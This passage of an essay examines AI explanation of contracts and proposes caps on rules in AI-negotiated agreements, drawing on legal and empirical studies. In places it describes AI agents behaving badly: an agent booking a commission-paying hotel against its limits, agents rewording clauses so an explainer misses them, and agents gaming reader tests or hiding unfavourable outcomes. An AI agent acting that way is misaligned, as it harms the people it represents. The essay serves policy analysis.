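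The prediction test is more encouraging, since it suggests that the best models are better than most lawyers at predicting what contracts usually contain. But an approver most needs to hear about unusual terms. A model that predicts a 30-day notice period may overlook that a contract requires 300 days, so a good test of an explainer would include contracts with non-standard wording. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) uses a related method, planting flaws such as omissions, inconsistent deadlines and misplaced disclosures in contracts to test whether models find them.

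### Do people understand more afterwards?

*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) tested PRISMe, a browser extension that uses AI to explain privacy policies, with 22 participants. PRISMe rates a website's policy, shows the main concerns on a dashboard and answers questions in a chat. Participants liked the overviews and being able to ask for more detail, but worried that the model might invent things or that someone could manipulate it.

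The researchers reviewed all the model's responses and found eight kinds of problem, including invented content, generic answers and euphemistic language. A euphemism is hard to catch because it can be true. For example, "The mill may adjust the price" is a gentle way to describe a clause that lets the mill double the price.

They then changed the chat so that the program first retrieved relevant passages from the policy and the model answered from those. When they reran the participants' questions, the invented content disappeared and the system was harder to manipulate, but it declined to answer some questions that went beyond the policy. That is probably a good trade for an approver, although a bakery owner will often want to know something the contract doesn't cover, such as whether $50 is a normal supplement.

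The study was mainly qualitative, and the researchers did not set out to measure whether people behaved differently outside the laboratory. They cite another experiment, by Sun and colleagues, in which an AI agent improved people's understanding of privacy policies, reduced their mental effort and made them more confident. Greater confidence is welcome only if accuracy also improves, and among the homeowners who read their insurance wording, it often did not.

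That insurance experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with an AI explanation. One group would get the policy passage, another would get an AI explanation of it, and a third would get both. All three would then judge the same seven losses. The results would be better evidence of whether explanation can replace a cap than a test in which models answer the questions themselves.

### The clause that the experts missed

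The insurance experiment also produced a small test of human review. Schwarcz and colleagues had to know whether the policy paid in each story before marking any answers. Two of them, both law professors with insurance expertise, wrote the stories and decided the answers, and all four researchers then reviewed them. As a further check, they gave the stories and the policy wording to several OpenAI models, including o3, then the company's most advanced reasoning model.

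The models gave the same answer as the researchers on every story except the one about the deck that collapsed because of hidden termites. The researchers had decided that the policy clearly covered it, but the o3 analysis cited the later clause that limits cover to the collapse of a building. The researchers agreed and reversed their answer. They reported that, after reaching a conclusion, they had failed to take in the text that contradicted it.

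These specialists were reading a short passage, and they had a strong reason to be careful because their results depended on the answer. Four people reviewed it and still missed the mistake. A board member or a shop owner with sixty pages to read will presumably do worse, so AI explanation should not be judged against a human reader who never misses anything.

The researchers didn't have to trust o3, because it pointed to a particular clause that they could reread themselves. An objection to a specific clause is much easier to check than an assurance that the contract is fine. But most approvers are less able to check an objection than a professor of insurance law is, and even an expert would struggle if the model raised fifty objections, most of them mistaken.

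This is only one clause, so it can't provide an error rate for either side. When the researchers and the models agreed, they may both have been wrong.

### Searching for outcomes that nobody wanted

An accurate explanation can still leave the approver unaware of a bad consequence. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) suggests a way to look for such consequences before anybody signs.

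The system is mainly meant to stop AI agents from breaking agreements. The parties write the terms in a formal language that a computer can check. Before an agent can make a payment or send a document, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects every term. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the hotel has no qualifying rating.

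The Airlock will enforce a badly chosen term just as strictly as a good one. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require them to be for the same place and days. An agent could then satisfy the contract by booking a flight to Rome in May and a hotel in Oslo in June, even though the trip would be useless.

They propose an AI "formalizer" to help the parties before they sign. It would work in three steps:

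1. Draft formal clauses from what the parties say they want.
2. Explain those clauses in ordinary language.
3. Search for outcomes that obey every clause but may defeat the purpose of the deal, and show them to the parties.

Let C be the set of outcomes the contract allows and S the set of outcomes the family would accept. The family is safe if every outcome in C is also in S. The second step describes C in words, which leaves the family to work out what might be in it. The third step looks for a specific outcome that is in C but not in S, such as a hotel in Oslo when the family is in Rome. The family can recognize that problem without understanding formal logic.

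The paper's travel contract shows why this could be useful. Its formula requires a booking for each of the three nights but doesn't require them to be at the same hotel. The agency's agent could therefore move the family every night and still collect its €300 fee.

The flour contract could have a similar flaw. If it requires the mill to deliver 52 consignments during the year, the mill could deliver all of them on 30 December. Adding a condition such as "one each week" would fix this. A strict cap on conditions might prevent that fix, in which case the shorter contract would be more dangerous.

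Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested the formalizer and say that its effectiveness still needs evaluation. S exists only in the family's head, so the agent has to guess which outcomes they would dislike. There may also be too many outcomes to show. With ten yes-or-no conditions, a program can examine all 1,024 combinations, but a person will look at perhaps five. Whoever chooses those five has a good deal of influence over the decision. If the mill's agent runs the search, it has no reason to show the owner an outcome that is bad only for the bakery.

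### Ricardian contracts

Pairing ordinary language with machine-readable terms is a much older idea. In the mid-1990s, the financial cryptographer Ian Grigg devised the Ricardian contract for Ricardo, a system for issuing and trading digital assets. The contract is a single document that contains both legal prose and labelled values that software can read, such as the currency or the face value of a bond. The issuer signs it digitally. A program then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the document. Each transaction refers to that hash, so everybody can tell which text governs the transaction.

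A Ricardian flour contract would put the sentence "the price rises to $850 when wheat passes $9" in the same file as the values 850 and 9. The owner could read the document that the payment software uses, and the mill could not secretly replace it afterwards.

But the hash doesn't show that the two parts agree. If the sentence gives $9 and the value is 8, the signature and hash will still be valid, and the software will charge the higher price too early. The prose can also be as long and tangled as any other contract. Grigg's design protects the text from tampering, whereas the formalizer is supposed to help people find out what it allows.

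If the hash also covered the AI explanation, an owner could later prove exactly what explanation they had received. That would help in a dispute, though it would not by itself make the explanation binding.

### Is approving a summary the same as approving the agreement?

Any explanation shorter than the contract leaves something out. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity to the original. A summary made of key sentences copied from the original keeps their wording but may be long or disjointed, while one written in new sentences is easier to follow but more likely to contain made-up details.

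Even a single sentence is hard to simplify safely. For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators compared legal sentences with simplified versions. Most were reluctant to call any two equivalent, so the researchers adopted a less absolute scale. The researchers also warn about omissions, such as a simplified clause that drops the maximum amount of cover.

An AI explainer has two advantages over a printed key-facts document. The owner can ask it for whatever is missing, and it can concentrate on what that owner cares about. Huang, August and Sundaram (2025), who developed a reading aid for online terms after studying how 20 people read them, say contracts are hard to simplify partly because they connect to readers' own values. But the owner can ask only about things they suspect, and few people would think to ask whether all 52 consignments could arrive on one day.

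The best argument for accepting AI explanations is that approvers have always relied on other people to read for them. A board approves a merger after its lawyers explain it, and few people would deny that the board consented just because the directors skipped the annexes. If a lawyer's summary is good enough, it seems inconsistent to reject one from an AI system that makes fewer mistakes and costs far less.

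This is a good argument against requiring the approver to understand every clause personally, but a weaker one for trusting the agent that made the deal. A lawyer generally may not act for both sides in a negotiation, and a client who loses money through careless advice can sue. An agent that explains its own contract is checking its own work, and any misunderstanding of the owner's wishes may affect both the contract and the explanation. The owner could ask a second system from another company, as Schwarcz and colleagues in effect did with o3, but two models with similar training may overlook the same clause.

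#### When the other side knows the explainer

How accurate an explainer must be depends on whether anyone is trying to deceive it. Suppose, as before, that the two hundred clauses are worth $1,000 to the bakery and a version with only four is worth $20. Some long contracts also contain a bad clause that would cost the owner $2,000, and the owner would spot it in the short version. If p is the share of long contracts with a bad clause that the explainer misses, then, ignoring reading time, the long contract is better when:

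1,000 − 2,000p > 20

This holds as long as p is below 49%. If one contract in ten has a bad clause and the explainer catches only 24% of them, p is 7.6%, and the long contract is worth $848 on average. Under these assumptions, even a poor explainer is much better than a cap of four, because the useful clauses protect the bakery whether or not anyone explains them well.

The calculation changes if the mill can test its drafts on the same explainer. Its agent can reword a bad clause until the explanation no longer mentions it, then put that wording in every contract. As p approaches 100%, the owner's average loss approaches $1,000, and the owner would be better off with the cap. Arbel and Becher warned in 2022 that sophisticated parties could exploit the models behind smart readers. Using an explainer that the mill can't predict, or several at once, would make this harder.

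Better explainers could also weaken other protections. Elvy's review notes Arbel and Becher's concern that courts may rely too much on consumers' access to these tools. A judge might enforce a harsh term because the consumer could have asked an AI system about it, even if the answer would have been wrong. The review adds that businesses might offer better terms to people they expect to use these tools, and worse terms to everyone else.

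Firms may also respond by writing less. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman suggests that AI could make contracts less complete rather than more. A customer's AI system can readily find arguments against a clear exclusion, so firms may prefer phrases such as "reasonable wear and tear" or "in the landlord's reasonable judgment". An explainer can flag "a reasonable supplement" as vague and perhaps estimate what a court would allow, but it can't tell the bakery's owner what the mill will charge.

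## How could a cap on AI-negotiated agreements be written?

Under the American consumer statutes described earlier, an unreadable contract is still binding, and the firm pays a small penalty. Several law professors propose instead that people should not be bound by a contract or clause they cannot understand. Their proposals are a useful starting point for a cap, although they mostly deal with standard contracts that firms write for consumers.

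### Contracts that bind only if people can understand them

In *Why a New Deal Must Address the Readability of U.S. Consumer Contracts*, Rustad proposes making a consumer contract enforceable only if it has a Flesch Reading Ease score of at least 60 and a grade level of eight or lower. A company could check both numbers before publishing its terms. Few large companies would pass today. The terms of the 100 largest American retailers had an overall score of 38 in Rustad's study, and even Microsoft's agreement, at 58.8 and a ninth-grade level, would narrowly fail.

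Rustad would test individual clauses as well as whole contracts, so a company couldn't hide a difficult clause in an otherwise easy text. At the 50 largest banks, contracts had a grade level of 13 overall, but their warranty disclaimers had a grade level of 21.

Drafters could still easily satisfy the rule without helping anyone. The flour clause with four "buts" would be unenforceable as one sentence, but splitting it into five would make it binding. Rustad also expects the standard to protect American companies in Europe, which seems optimistic because the *Kásler* judgment requires that consumers be able to evaluate a term's economic effects. Rustad's other reforms may do more good, because banning liability caps, compulsory arbitration and warranty disclaimers in consumer contracts would protect even people who never open the terms.

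*The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* (Blasie, 2024) proposes judging contracts by evidence instead of the formula. Sellers who offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts would have to make them understandable to the average intended consumer, and each side in a dispute could bring experts and test results. A contract or provision that this consumer couldn't understand would be treated as never having existed. Other legal doctrines would prevent windfalls, so a tenant with an incomprehensible lease would still owe rent.

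The evidence matters because a judge who relies on impressions can excuse almost any text. Blasie gives the example of *Romero v. Allstate* (2014), in which insurance agents challenged a waiver of legal claims written as one 203-word sentence, although a federal regulation required plain language. The company's own representative could not explain several of the terms. The court upheld the waiver anyway, partly because the agents were experienced businesspeople.

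### Who should have to test the wording?

Schwarcz and colleagues want courts to refuse to enforce consumer terms that surveys show typical readers misunderstand. They suggest the consumer supply the survey, which would discourage weak claims but make the remedy too expensive to use in a dispute over $50.

Boardman's tested-language defence, proposed in 2010, would leave the job of testing policy wording to the insurer. *Contra Proferentem* (Boardman, 2006) describes unclear standard wording as a private conversation between drafters and courts that excludes the consumer. Courts usually interpret ambiguous insurance wording against the insurer. The defence would let the insurer rebut that interpretation with its test results, and this added certainty would give it a reason to test the wording before selling the policy.

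But the insurer can also choose easy questions. In the home insurance experiment, it could have asked about the earthquake that shook a house and left out the one that started a fire. A sensible version of the defence would protect the insurer only in situations like those it had tested. Courts should also see the unfavourable tests. Blasie recounts that AT&T tested an envelope, a cover letter and a contract to make sure customers would not read a new arbitration clause.

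### Pointing out only the surprises

Ayres and Schwartz, in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, think it is pointless to ask people to read everything. Their proposal has four main steps:

1. A large seller surveys customers about what they think the contract says.
2. Terms that are at least as good as customers expect bind them, even if the seller buries those terms.
3. Terms that are worse than customers expect bind them only if the seller lists them in a standard warning box, with the most important first, and customers accept them separately.
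4. The seller tests whether most people who read the box understand the consequences.

Ayres and Schwartz surveyed 242 Facebook users and found that many terms met or exceeded their expectations, while a few were unexpectedly bad. They also cite research on American adjustable-rate mortgages, which found that about 40% of borrowers thought their rate could rise by at most one percentage point at each adjustment, though fewer than 2% of such loans had a limit that low. A warning about that one term would have helped those borrowers much more than an easier contract.

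Blasie objects that a warning box helps people notice a term but not understand it, though the fourth step addresses much of that objection. The survey is a greater difficulty for AI-negotiated agreements. It works because millions of people accept the same Facebook terms, but the bakery's flour contract may have only one customer.

The bakery's agent could try a smaller version. Before showing the contract, it could ask the owner what the bakery should pay if wheat is expensive and snow delays the flour. It would then show only the answers that differ from the contract. The owner would read very little, but the agent's choice of questions would matter a lot.

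None of these proposals addresses agreements that AI agents negotiate with each other. Blasie's duty probably wouldn't cover them, because it applies only to contracts that the consumer cannot negotiate. The nearest proposal is Greenwood and Stern's suggestion, in the Stanford Law School article on AI agents, that people and agents could share a library of standard terms. That isn't a cap, but it might reduce the amount of new text in each agreement.

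### Five design choices

| Choice | Failure to prevent | Safer option |
|---|---|---|
| What to count | Full stops improve the score but the conditions remain | Count separate rules and exceptions |
| Which documents to include | Thirty pages of prices move to an annex | Include everything a reader needs to work out what anyone owes |
| Which text prevails | A summary leaves out a charge | Omitted text can reduce what someone owes but not increase it |
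| Formula or readers | An AI agent rewrites the text until it scores well | Use a formula to reject bad drafts, then test readers on situations the drafter did not choose |
| What follows from a breach | One side uses the breach to escape a deal it regrets | Check the agreement before it takes effect |

The experiment with artificial bank regulations gives some support for counting rules as a way to measure complexity. Reader tests have a precedent in drug labelling. Schwarcz and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration expects makers of non-prescription drugs to test whether consumers understand proposed labels.

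AI negotiation makes the third and fifth choices harder. Consumer law often resolves doubts against the side that wrote the text, but two agents may have written it together. Under a rule that doesn't depend on authorship, terms left out of the summary could reduce what someone owes but not increase it. If the summary of the flour contract mentions the $50 increase but not the exception for late flour, the bakery keeps the exception, so the mill also has a reason to check the summary.

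Voiding an agreement that exceeds the cap could also hurt the side that most needs it. Suppose the upstream town signs a water agreement that is too long, and a drought follows. The town could then use the agreement's length to get out of it and keep its water.

### A sample rule for the two towns

The rule below is an illustration made for this text. It is not an existing law, and nobody has tested it.

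1. The agreement includes every annex, definition, program and outside document that a reader needs to work out what a party owes.
2. It may contain at most eight rules. Each line of a table counts as one rule, as does each exception. A formula counts once for every quantity in it.
3. If somebody will decide an obligation later, the agreement must name that person and state the least and the most they can require. This counts as one rule.
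4. An independent examiner gives 20 people similar to the approvers five situations each and asks what the parties owe. At least 80 of the 100 answers must be correct.
5. If there is a summary, text that it omits can reduce what a party owes but not increase it.
6. The agreement takes effect only after the examiner confirms that it meets these conditions. Neither party can later escape it by showing that the examiner was wrong.

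The limit of eight is arbitrary. The 80% mark is what American borrowers achieved with the redesigned mortgage form, so it is demanding but probably attainable.

With the earlier loss formula for rainfall, reservoir level and summer heat, and a loss of $1 million a season from the best fixed release, the possible versions compare as follows:

| Version of the agreement | Rules | Within the limit? | Average loss per season |
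|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cases, one line each | 64 | No | $62,500 |
| The same 64 cases, in three tables of four lines | 12 | No | $62,500 |
| Eight cases, in three tables of two lines | 6 | Yes | $250,000 |
| Four cases, covering rainfall and reservoir level | 4 | Yes | $500,000 |
| One formula with three quantities | 3 | Yes | None, if each effect is a straight line |

The 64-case version exceeds the limit. If the towns switch to the four-case version, which is within it, they lose an extra $437,500 a season, and the agreement no longer adjusts for a hot summer. But the four-case version uses only half of their allowance, and six lines covering all three conditions would cut the loss in half.

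The formula does best, even with an additional rule to guarantee the hospital a minimum supply. A limit on rules therefore gives the agents a reason to express the deal compactly. However, some readers may find a formula harder to use than a table, and a formula can hide a bad price, as happened with the structured investment products. The fourth condition of the sample rule would catch a formula that is too hard to use but not one that hides a bad price, because readers can calculate a release correctly without knowing whether it is fair.

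#### Where an evasive drafter would go next

Moving the 64 lines to an annex, a definition or a computer program would not evade the cap, because the first condition would still count them. However, the drafter could evade it by splitting the lines among eight agreements of eight lines each. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all agreements between the same towns on the same subject, and the drafter might respond by creating a separate water company to sign some of them. The rule would also have to count amendments, or the towns' agents could add eight lines every month.

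The drafter could also replace most of the lines with "the upstream engineer sets the release in a drought". The third condition requires a minimum and a maximum, but the agreement could set the minimum at zero and the maximum at the entire reservoir. The text would pass the count, and readers might answer the questions correctly. The council would at least see how much power it was giving the engineer, which it could not have seen from the words "a reasonable release".

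Repeated testing is another way around the rule. If readers of a text answer correctly 75% of the time and their answers are independent, there is about a 15% chance that 80 or more out of 100 answers will be correct. An agent that submits five slightly different drafts of equal quality therefore has a better than even chance that at least one will pass. The examiner could prevent this by charging for each attempt and requiring a higher score after a failure.

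No count can detect a condition that the agents left out. An agreement that doesn't mention heat looks simpler than one that does, so the examiner should include a very hot summer among the five situations. If the readers all say that the agreement doesn't answer the question, the councils have found a gap that the count missed.

### Softer limits

A hard limit is easy to check, but it treats every rule as equally valuable. A shared allowance would let the towns decide where to use their rules. Suppose they have 24 rules to divide among agreements on water, roads and waste. They could put 12 in the water agreement and six in each of the others. A 12-rule water agreement would save $187,500 a season compared with a six-rule one, so this split is worthwhile if the other two agreements lose less than that. The councils should approve the allocation themselves, because an agent could use up the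 allowance on harmless details and leave an important decision vague.

A duty to justify rules beyond the limit would let the towns exceed it if the benefit outweighed the extra reading. At the ten minutes per line assumed earlier, reading 64 lines instead of four costs about $9,000 of nine councillors' time, far less than the $437,500 saved each season. For 20,000 voters, the extra reading costs about $4 million, so the longer text pays off only if the agreement lasts at least ten seasons. The three tables of four lines would pay off in the second season.

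These calculations depend on estimates that the towns' agents would probably supply, and an AI system can write a persuasive justification for almost anything. An independent examiner should check the estimates, and the side that wants the extra rules could pay for the check. A flat fee may also discourage agents from asking for rules that are worth only a few dollars.

#### Standard terms with names

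Reusable terms could reduce reading without removing conditions. Greenwood and Stern compare their library of terms to Creative Commons licences, which let authors choose from a small set of standard permissions. The flour contract might include the line "Late Delivery Term 3, 2027 edition applies". If an owner spent 30 minutes learning that term and then used it in ten contracts, that would average three minutes per contract.

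This is also incorporation by reference, so the library would need strict conditions. Each edition should stay fixed, and the parties shouldn't be able to change a term's wording while keeping its name. If a term met those conditions and passed a reader test, a cap could count it as one rule, however long it was.

Standardisation alone is not enough, since the home insurance passages that misled so many readers were standard wording. Terms that are clear on their own can conflict when combined, like the two that accidentally promised a free pizza, so the library's operator should test common combinations. The operator should be independent of the companies that use the terms. French (2017) warns that insurers can capture the regulators who approve policy wording, and proposes that an independent third party write the policies instead.

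### Different approvers, different examiners

Testing every consumer contract on 20 people would cost more than many of the contracts are worth. Tested standard terms, bans on the worst terms and a short list of surprising terms would serve consumers better. Consumers rarely have time to justify excess rules, so a hard limit on all other terms makes sense.

A regulator could check the company that provides the AI agent rather than every contract, for example by testing a random sample of its agreements each month. Ayres and Schwartz would require surveys only from sellers with more than 500 employees or over $20 million in yearly retail sales. Smaller sellers would copy the warnings required of larger competitors for similar terms. An AI platform that negotiates for a million households should count as large, even if each contract is small.

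Regulators can leave some of the checking to others. Ayres and Schwartz would let competitors, consumer groups and academics submit studies showing that customers misunderstand a term, which could oblige the seller to warn about it. Competitors have a strong motive to find such terms. In University of Michigan Law School's *Logue on New Research Suggesting Many Homeowners Don't Understand Their Insurance Policy* (2026), Kyle Logue, one of the researchers behind the home insurance experiment, suggests taking similar evidence to state insurance regulators. Israel has gone further, with an agency that sometimes screens standard contracts in advance and removes or changes unfair terms.

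Small firms need much of the same protection. Blasie would include them because a bakery may have no more power over its internet contract than a household does. Business experience does not guarantee understanding either. Blasie cites an estimate by Cerebro Capital that 38% of mid-sized companies had unknowingly broken a loan agreement. Cerebro sells software for monitoring such loans, so it has an interest in a high figure.

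A limit of eight rules would prohibit most merger agreements, so a duty to justify complexity to the board suits large firms better. The board could ask a law firm that didn't work on the deal to identify the largest possible losses and any later decisions the agreement leaves to others. The firm's fee should not depend on whether the merger goes ahead.

Public bodies should publish the full text and the examiner's results before anyone votes. For an agreement between two towns, the councils could appoint the examiner jointly so that neither controls the questions. A referendum needs a stricter limit. An electoral commission could test the ballot text on readers and refuse to set a voting date until enough of them understood it, while a parliamentary committee studied the technical annexes. The commission would also need to check that the ballot text mentioned every major cost or transfer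 of power in the annexes.
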